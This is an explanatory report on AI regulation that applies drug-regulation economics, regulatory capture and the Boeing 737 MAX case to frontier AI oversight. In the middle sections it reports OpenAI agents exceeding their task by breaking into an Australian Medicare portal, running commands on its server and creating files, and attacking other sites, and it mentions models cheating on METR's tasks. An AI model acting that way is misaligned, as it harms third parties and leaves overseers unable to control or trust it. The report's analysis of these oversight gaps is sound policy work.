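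The results support the prediction about long testing better than the one about short testing. Among drugs that larger firms had spent more than ten years developing, those from more experienced firms were withdrawn from foreign markets less often. An increase in experience of one standard deviation was associated with a withdrawal rate nine percentage points lower, which is nearly the whole rate in that group. The label data showed the same pattern, but the differences were half a line of text or less, and one of the two estimates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

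The model predicts that more experienced firms will have more bad approvals when testing is short. The label data showed this clearly in only one sample, which contained 18 drugs. When Carpenter and Ting extended the cut-off from six to eight years of development, the sample grew to 34 and the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect in the withdrawal data was also in the predicted direction, but chance could explain it.

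Carpenter and Ting tested the effect of submission costs using a 1992 law that charged drug firms a fee for each application to pay for more reviewers. Reviews became faster, which was worth far more to firms than the fee, so Carpenter and Ting treat the law as a cut in the cost of submission. Faster review was associated with fewer mistaken approvals in all four of their estimates, two of which were statistically significant, contrary to the common belief that hurrying the FDA makes it careless. They warn that other changes after 1992, such as better methods of spotting a drug's dangers before approval, could be responsible.

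These data cannot show that firms knew something the FDA did not. A new warning on a label may describe a side effect that nobody knew about at the time of approval, which would be a case of ambiguity. A drug may be missing from foreign markets because its maker never applied there. The statistical test also omits mistaken refusals, because regulators rarely learn which rejected drugs were good. The reversal is an unusual prediction, so finding part of it in two data sets supports the model, but other explanations could account for the same pattern.

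### How the problem differs for AI

The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that everyone sees the experiments. An AI developer can run tests in private and report only the ones that went well. Suppose each firm in the worked example could secretly run ten experiments and show the regulator a single success. With one experiment that everyone sees, the high type has a success to show 30% of the time and the low type 20%. With ten secret experiments, the figures are 91% and 79%, so a reported success is weak evidence that the firm is a high type.

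A regulator that accepts developers' reports without question will approve too many products. If it suspects that developers are hiding failures, it will discount every report, including the honest ones, and refuse some good products.

Outside testers also depend on developers for some of their evidence. The scores that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol may have been complete and accurate, but METR would have had trouble noticing if an unfavourable one was missing.

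The product in the model also stays the same after testing, whereas a developer can keep changing an AI system. A pass is evidence only about the version tested. The developer knows what it has changed since then, but the regulator may not.

Drug companies in the model earn nothing from a product until the regulator approves it, but AI developers can use a system inside the company long before they release it. Under EO 14409, the government asks for early access only in the last weeks before a system goes to trusted partners, so until then it may know nothing about what the system has been doing.

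Developers can also delay telling anyone when something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) described how a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

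In all these cases the developer has information that it could share. The model also assumes that the firm always has the better estimate of quality, which is doubtful for AI. In the biology trial, the researchers and the developers of the AI models had the same wide interval, and full disclosure would not have narrowed it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them. We can use these records to distinguish what OpenAI knew from what nobody knew.

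OpenAI had given the agent a research question about public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files, listed files, and created a small test file on the server.

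OpenAI said it found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then began searching its old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

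Staff there first saw the email nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. By then, the agency's head of information security had told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

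OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical contacts. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

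By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to report such a breach, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He promised mandatory reporting and an AI regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

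The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the one on reporting, which is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government did not publish the review's findings. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a press report, said the breach had broken no existing law and OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

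Ninety-two days passed between the breach and the day the Prime Minister's office heard of it:

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Probably nobody for most of it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, and from 11 September parts of the Australian government |

The documents show only that OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, so it may have found the breach some days earlier. Even allowing for that, for about a third of the delay OpenAI knew about the breach and regulators did not. For more than half of the delay, OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but had not looked. A duty to report known incidents would not have shortened that period unless it also required developers to look for incidents.

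OpenAI said in October that its review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the $10 million annual budget of the US government's testing centre would run out in under three weeks. A regulator with full access to the same logs could not afford to read them, so it would still depend on the developer to find the important parts.

If a regulator had been reviewing this model in late August, OpenAI would have known that an agent running on it had broken into a government server, but the regulator would have known only if OpenAI had chosen to tell it. The case is not a mistaken approval in the ordinary sense, because no Australian official had cleared the model or had the power to stop OpenAI from using it internally.

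### Whether the power to refuse makes developers reveal more

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, argues that a regulator can reduce information asymmetry if developers need its approval. It recommends that any system of AI regulation require approval at set stages, partly because this makes firms more open.

In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required toxicity tests, so Massengill had no results to hide from regulators. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

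Firms in Carpenter and Ting's model run experiments only because they cannot win approval without them. If the regulator lost its veto, they would sell their products at once and save the cost of testing.

A veto can also push firms to disclose results they already have. If the regulator refuses any application with a gap in it, a firm with good results will disclose them. The regulator can then infer that the firms still withholding results have worse ones, which gives the best of those firms a reason to disclose too, and the process repeats. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the regulator knows which results ought to exist and can check the ones it receives.

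*Certified Safe* proposes to meet those conditions with a process modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning to train a model above a certain size would first need permission, and would have to supply a timetable and a forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would propose an experiment for each. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

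Agreeing on the experiments in advance makes it much harder for a developer to run ten and report only one, because the regulator would notice that the other nine were missing. But the developer can still test the model privately and train it until it passes. The veto may even encourage this, since the developer now loses approval if a result is unfavourable. To learn about unfavourable results, a regulator therefore also needs some way to detect or punish concealment.

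*Certified Safe* supports its choice of model by citing the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, although the FAA had certified the plane.

Most of this pressure disappears when testing is voluntary. CAISI and UK AISI cannot forbid a release, so a developer can withhold a result or decline to take part without losing the legal right to sell its model. It may lose some trust among customers and officials, which is probably one reason the large developers cooperate. But an institute that depends on their cooperation has a reason not to press them too hard, in case they stop sharing.

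In June, the US government's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can force a model off the market without a licensing system. The possibility of another order may make developers more forthcoming. But the letter to Anthropic did not explain the government's concern in detail, and a veto leads developers to provide useful evidence only if they know what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

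A veto over release would also have made no difference to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* would have applied earlier, since it starts before training. But *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges, and the first is that a developer might use a model without permission inside its own company, where the regulator is least likely to find out.

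## The view that regulators come to serve the firms they oversee

A regulator that knows as much as the developer can still approve a dangerous system if it has come to put the developer's interests ahead of the public's. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. In the worked example, it led the regulator to give too little weight to harm and so approve a system it should have refused.

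Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A mistaken approval therefore does not prove capture, nor does heavy lobbying that fails to change policy. Officials can consult companies without being captured, and in AI they often have to, because the companies have much of the expertise.

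### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler published the best-known theory of capture in 1971. It holds that a rule can be worth a great deal to a few large firms while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms have more reason to organise and usually get their way. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) quotes Stigler's advice to researchers to look at who gains and who loses from a policy and deduce its real purpose from its effects.

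Stigler focused mainly on firms that use regulation to keep competitors out. A regulator captured this way makes mistaken refusals, blocking newcomers' good products. Later researchers extended the theory to firms that want weak rules for themselves, which leads to mistaken approvals. A large company might want both strict rules for its rivals and a lenient review of its own products.

Some writers doubt that AI firms' influence over their regulators is the main danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. It adds that many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, would also try to sway a central regulator. These groups would usually want it to restrict AI, so their influence would tend to make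 it refuse systems it should allow.

### How influence changes a judgement about danger

Firms often use money and lobbying to influence a regulator through the politicians who write its rules and set its budget. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on government review of new AI models after the technology industry raised last-minute concerns, according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. The order he signed in June, EO 14409, made the review voluntary. This could be capture, but Trump may have had the same doubts before the companies raised them.

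The prospect of a job can influence officials more directly. Someone who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to avoid angering it, and may give more weight to the downsides of delay than the public would. Companies also hire former officials for their contacts. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company.

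A regulator may also rely on the firm's experts to explain what the evidence means. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from companies that have a stake in the answer. This differs from information asymmetry because the regulator may have all the facts and still adopt the firm's reading of them. In the worked example, the regulator might accept the developer's estimate that a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous when independent experts would say 20%.

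A shared outlook can have the same effect without anyone offering or asking for anything. Officials and executives may have similar training, go to the same events and admire the same people. One expert told Wei and colleagues that company executives often present the engineers who build AI as the people who really understand it, and dismiss outside critics as out of date. An official who accepts this will tend to start with a low estimate of the danger and may sincerely believe it.

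A regulator with too few staff may let the firm's own employees check the product, which can make the test less reliable. Suppose those employees dismiss half of all warnings as false alarms because their employer wants the product on sale. The test then catches half as many dangerous systems as the regulator believes. In the worked example, a drop of that size was enough to make approval the wrong decision.

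### Why unclear evidence hides capture

Capture is easiest to spot when the evidence is clear. If tests showed that a model gave accurate instructions for making a weapon and the regulator approved it anyway, critics could point to the results. When the evidence is ambiguous, a captured official can give the same reasons for approval as an honest one.

With the test and weights in the worked example, the regulator should approve a system that passes if its chance of being dangerous was below about 8% before the test. Suppose informed estimates of that chance run from 1% to 20%, and an official privately believes it is 9% but writes down 7%. That turns a refusal into an approval, and nobody can show that 7% is wrong.

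The choice of method leaves officials similar discretion. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. An official who wanted to help OpenAI could cite the lowest figure and correctly say that it came from METR's usual method, but an official without that motive might do the same.

A pattern of decisions is better evidence of whether a regulator serves the firms it oversees than a single decision is. If an honest regulator would settle unclear cases in the developer's favour half the time, it would do so five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But nobody knows whether half is the right benchmark, and with so few frontier developers, it could take years to collect enough cases.

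A regulator has less room to favor a firm if it decides how to treat unclear results before it sees them. If outsiders can read that rule, they can check each decision against it. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that on 4 August 2026 the White House discussed its framework for reviewing frontier models with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that it had no plan to publish the details. The companies could therefore comment on a standard that the public could not see.

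### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case in which official investigators blamed capture for a mistaken approval. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. One faulty reading could therefore set it off, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected the plane's pitch.

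The MAX was the twelfth variant of the 737, a design the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing certificate. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. The FAA might have required that training if it had considered MCAS a major new system, so Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant.

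American law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to companies, as it did with Boeing for the MAX. Under this arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees checked Boeing's work on the government's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

The FAA also lacked important information about MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. They had concealed a change that let MCAS operate at much lower speeds. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

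The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months, collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were flawed.

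A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) was more restrained, and its summary does not use the word "capture". The OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, that the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's checkers independent enough of the company.

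Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee began a third inquiry after whistleblowers came forward. It partly covered the period after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also said that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

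The FAA gave its original approval largely because it lacked information. Boeing had partly concealed the system from FAA staff, so they could not assess it properly. But the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it depended on Boeing. With more of its own engineers on the project, it would have had a better chance of noticing the change to MCAS.

Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what the FAA did later. The agency learned more about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, yet it let the MAX keep flying for the 132 days before the second crash. This inaction amounted to a mistaken approval, though officials may have honestly believed that warning pilots would be enough while Boeing fixed the software. The simulator tests are the strongest evidence of capture, because by then the FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous.

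### What studies of AI companies have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to find out how companies try to influence AI policy in the United States. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most were with people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, while one was with a current congressional staff member and another with a former one. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

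They showed each expert a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. These were among the answers:

| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories or giving them computing power |
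| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of technology executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to candidates who oppose regulation |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

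The counts show what these experts noticed, which may differ from what influences policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The study covers lobbying over future laws, because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI at the time. It therefore offers no direct evidence that a company has influenced a decision about a particular model.

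In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Companies and governments most often justified such behaviour by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

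Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how common it is. Reporters write about conflict and wrongdoing more than about routine decisions, so a count of news stories cannot show how often companies get the decisions they want. Birhane and colleagues also define capture more broadly than Wei and colleagues do. A company that breaks copyright law has not captured a regulator unless it also influences how officials respond.

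Both studies suggest that companies influence policy more by shaping how people think about AI than by giving money. If so, a regulator with strict rules on gifts could still come to share the industry's view of which dangers matter.

### Testers that depend on access and political favour

CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers for access, and their findings can influence whether officials act and whether customers trust a model. A dispute with one developer could have ended CAISI's access to a fifth of the companies it covered in May 2026. A tester in that position may report a serious danger but soften a finding that is open to interpretation.

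CAISI also depends on the White House. The administration removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days over his ties to Anthropic. A rule against such ties could be a sensible protection against capture, because the director would have had to judge the models of Anthropic and its competitors. But later directors will know that the government can also dismiss them within days for political reasons.

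The details of the centre's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters. Without those details, outsiders can't easily check what the companies agreed to let the government test.

In September 2026 City AM, a London newspaper, reported that the US government had asked AI laboratories to hold models back from UK AISI until American tests were finished. UK AISI has no legal power to insist on earlier access. If developers agree to the request and keep their release dates, the British testers will have less time. If half the time meant 1,500 trials instead of 3,000, then by the 3/*n* rule a run without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%, instead of 0.1%.

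This pressure comes from a government, so it isn't industry capture as Wei and colleagues define it. It can still lead to mistaken approvals, because a tester that fears losing its access or its director has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. It can also lead to mistaken rejections if the government is hostile to a developer.

### How an honest regulator can favour large firms

Critics often suspect capture when a regulator treats large companies better than small ones. Drug regulation seems to be an example, since several studies found that the FDA approved drugs from larger or more experienced firms more quickly. Carpenter's 2004 paper shows mathematically that an honest regulator could produce the same pattern.

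His regulator is unsure how dangerous a new drug is and updates its estimate as trial results come in. It can approve the drug at any point, but it cannot repair the damage to its reputation if the drug turns out to harm people. Waiting brings more information, but patients who need the drug press the regulator to hurry. The best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls below a limit. That limit is stricter when the regulator is more uncertain, because waiting is then more valuable.

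Let *s* be the regulator's uncertainty before the review, measured as a variance, and let σ² be the amount of random noise in the trials. After a review of length *t*, the remaining uncertainty is:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

Part of *s* is uncertainty about the drug and part is uncertainty about the firm that made it. The regulator learns about a firm from its earlier products. In Carpenter's model, the uncertainty about a new firm is 1, and it falls to 1/10 once the regulator has approved nine of the firm's products.

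Suppose that uncertainty about the drug and σ² are both also 1. The total uncertainty is then 2 for the new firm and 1.1 for the familiar one. To reduce it to 0.5, the regulator needs a review of length 1.5 for the new firm but only 1.09 for the familiar firm. Large firms submit more products, so they tend to be more familiar and get faster approvals, even though the regulator doesn't favor them. A familiar firm can get faster approval than a new one even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator has a better idea of what to expect from it.

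Large firms may also gain from being first to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing for new drugs once they have one that works for them. If 1,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, approving it satisfies 500 people. A second drug that cures 80% would satisfy only 400 of the 500 people still sick. The regulator therefore faces less pressure to approve the second drug quickly, even though it is better. Large firms can more easily afford to enter a new market early, so they benefit more often.

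Capture and honest learning lead to different predictions, which researchers can test:

| Evidence | If the regulator is learning | If firms have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms' advantage, compared with small firms that have made as many applications | Shrinks or disappears | Remains |
| A firm's safety record | Strongly affects decisions | No particular effect expected |
| The advantage of being first to treat a disease | Depends on how well patients organise | Depends on how well firms organise |

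Carpenter does not rule out capture. A firm with political influence would gain even more from being first, so the two explanations can both be true of the same agency. His model, which concerns how quickly a regulator approves products from different firms, shows that favourable treatment is weak evidence of capture, but it does not show that the approvals are sound. In the Carpenter and Ting model, even an honest regulator approves some bad products.

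His model assumes that a firm's underlying safety stays the same, so that its past products are a good guide to the next one. This assumption may not have held for Boeing. The FAA had dealt with the 737 for half a century, and the House committee's staff describe how Boeing's culture changed after a merger. Officials who had not been captured could still have trusted Boeing because of its record and been wrong about the MAX.

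There are too few frontier developers and official decisions to run Carpenter's statistical tests on AI, but his point about safety records suggests a simpler check. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Australian Medicare portal. A regulator that learns from experience should therefore examine OpenAI's next models more strictly than it would have before. If it becomes more lenient without new evidence of safety, capture becomes a more likely explanation.

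### Protecting a regulator's independence

Independent funding removes one way for companies to put pressure on a regulator, even if the money comes from industry. American law, for example, requires drug companies to pay a fee with each application, so a company cannot withhold the money to punish an unfavourable decision. But AI developers can still withhold access to their models from CAISI and UK AISI, so a legal right to test those models would do more for the two institutes' independence than a larger budget alone.

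Legal protection for an agency's leaders would help them resist political pressure. If a director had a fixed term and the government could dismiss them only for stated reasons, they would find it easier to publish a finding that ministers or companies disliked. The government would also have to examine a candidate's ties to developers before appointing them.

Limits on officials moving to jobs in industry reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger and better-enforced rules on what officials may do after leaving government. One of their experts said that government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, partly because the reviewers don't know the field.

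Strict limits on hiring from industry would also exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best, since many of them have worked for a developer. Suppose a regulator replaced its experienced testers with independent but less skilled ones, who caught 60% of dangerous systems instead of 80%. If 5% of the systems tested were dangerous, the number of dangerous systems that pass would double, from 10 to 20 per thousand tested. A regulator would lose less expertise by making officials wait before joining a company they have judged than by banning hires from industry.

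In-house expertise reduces both capture and information asymmetry, because officials who can run their own tests and question a developer's reading of the results have less need to take the developer's word. Wei and colleagues suggest attracting experts with better pay and working conditions, and investing public money in computing. But experts from the industry may bring its outlook with them, and many of the people interviewed thought specific rules could do little about a shared outlook. Giving critics from outside the industry a formal role early in a review would at least make officials hear another interpretation.

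When a regulator delegates testing, it needs enough staff to check the work and some way to protect the firm's checkers from their managers. The inspector general made 14 recommendations after the 737 MAX audit, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The inspector general's website lists two as still open. One is to update the FAA's rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology, a gap that was part of the problem with MCAS.

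According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the influence of tobacco, drug and oil companies. They call for separating public from private interests and for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. One such rule could require a public record of meetings, though an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected this to help only slightly.

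Governments can also separate the job of promoting an industry from that of overseeing it. An agency with both duties may see refusing an approval as a failure to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, so the same conflict could arise there. But changing an agency's legal duties doesn't necessarily change how its staff work. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, more than 20 years before the agency certified the 737 MAX.

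## The view that regulators are more likely to block safe systems

Information asymmetry and capture both push a regulator towards mistaken approvals, but many economists who study drug regulation think the pressure towards mistaken refusals and delays is stronger. In their view, officials take the blame for harm they allow but hardly ever for benefits they delay, so they refuse or stall too many acceptably safe products.

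### Blame for harm and blame for delay

The economist Milton Friedman made this case in *Frustrating Drug Advancement*, a 1973 Newsweek column. He asked readers to imagine being an FDA official judging a new drug. If the official approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, newspapers will put the official's name on the front page. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved thousands of lives, hardly anyone will find out, because the people who die don't know that the drug would have helped them. Anyone in the job would face this pressure, including honest and competent officials.

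Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, became famous for holding up thalidomide's American application because she wanted better evidence of safety. President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. She deserved it, but it is hard to think of an official who became famous for approving a good drug early.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay critical of the agency, quotes Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The refusal did not hold up approval for long, as the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application. Miller calls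 the supervisor's attitude typical, but we can't tell from one former official's memories how often it changed a decision.

The essay also argues that mistaken refusals last longer than mistaken approvals, because officials rarely find out about them. A bad drug on the market makes people ill, and doctors complain until someone withdraws it, but keeping a good drug off the market produces no such evidence. This argument applies even to officials who don't care about blame.

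The worked example used earlier can show how much blame might matter. With harm weighted at 50 times the benefit, a regulator serving the public should approve when *q*, the chance of danger, is below about 2%. Now take an official who cares only about blame. The public blames the official for a share *a* of the harm from a mistaken approval and a share *b* of the benefit lost to a mistaken refusal. The official approves when *b*(1 − *q*) is greater than 50*aq*, which means:

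*q* < *b* / (*b* + 50*a*)

| Share of harm blamed on the official | Share of lost benefit blamed on the official | The official approves if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 2% |
| All | A tenth | 0.2% |
| A fifth | All | 9% |

Friedman's official gets full blame for harm and little for delay, so he blocks many systems that the public would want. But the bias depends on the ratio between these two shares of blame. If people always notice delay and seldom trace harm back to the decision, the same self-protective official approves systems that the public would want to block. His threshold is then 9%, the same as the captured regulator's in the earlier example, though he has no ties to the industry.

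### What the 1962 drug law cost

Friedman drew on the economist Sam Peltzman's attempt to measure the cost of strict drug regulation. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman studied the law that Congress passed in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Until then, a firm could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object to its evidence of safety within a set time. The new law also required firms to show that a drug worked, and it removed the deadline, so they could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it.

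Peltzman counted new drugs, meaning those whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States. He used the figures from before 1962 to estimate how the yearly number depended on the size of the market. From this he predicted that, without the law, about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962, much as before, but the actual number was about 16.

Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs were ones that did not work. If they were, doctors before 1962 would often have tried a new drug, found it useless and stopped prescribing it, and they would have done this less often afterwards. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the market had already punished the sellers of useless drugs, and that the law's net effect on patients was like a tax of 5% to 10% on the drugs they bought.

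Later researchers agreed that new drugs had become scarcer but questioned how much of the fall was due to the law. The number of new drugs had begun to drop before 1962, and it dropped abroad too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had no equally strict law. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that something else, perhaps a shortage of good leads, was holding back research in both countries. The American law may explain why the fall was larger in the United States, but its effect would then be smaller than Peltzman found.

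Peltzman's method also assumes that doctors could tell from experience whether a drug worked. The FDA had reason to doubt this. After the National Academy of Sciences reviewed some 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962, the agency judged more than 1,000 ineffective.

Even if Peltzman was right about the cost, he did not test Friedman's explanation of it. Showing that a drug works takes large and expensive trials, so new drugs would have become scarcer even if no official had feared blame.

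### Patients who notice the delay

Carpenter, who built the models of drug approval described earlier, has argued that delay is far more visible than it was when Friedman wrote. By the late 1980s AIDS activists were demonstrating outside the FDA, and groups for other diseases learned from them. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter studied how long the agency took to review several hundred drugs. It moved faster when the press gave the disease more coverage and when the patients' organisations were wealthier. Some of this may be because the agency reviews drugs for serious diseases faster, and those diseases also attract more coverage and donations. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that officials face no consequences for delay.

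*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* accepts that AIDS patients made officials uncomfortable, but treats them as a rare exception and adds that an official can always claim to have been doing the job properly. Both sides could be right about different drugs. People who are already ill can campaign for a treatment they have heard of, but people who will fall ill next year cannot, and their deaths may appear only in a rough estimate like Wardell's for beta-blockers.

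### Who would blame an official for delaying an AI model

Frontier developers can hold officials accountable for delay more easily than patients can. When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares (Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). A developer knows which product is waiting and roughly how much each week of delay costs, and it can phone ministers. Its customers also notice if the government withdraws a model they already use.

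Critics also argue that delay helps rival states. AI Central's newsletter, *Investor and Informant*, reported that two Chinese developers released new models within a day of the action against Anthropic. Shares in one of them, Zhipu, closed up 33% the following Monday. Both companies must have been preparing those releases for some time, but the timing gave critics an immediate example.

Harm from an AI model may be harder to trace than harm from a drug. A patient's records usually show which drugs they took, but a company that loses data to hackers may never learn whether an AI model helped the hackers, or which one. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its own agent had broken into the Medicare portal, although the evidence was in its logs.

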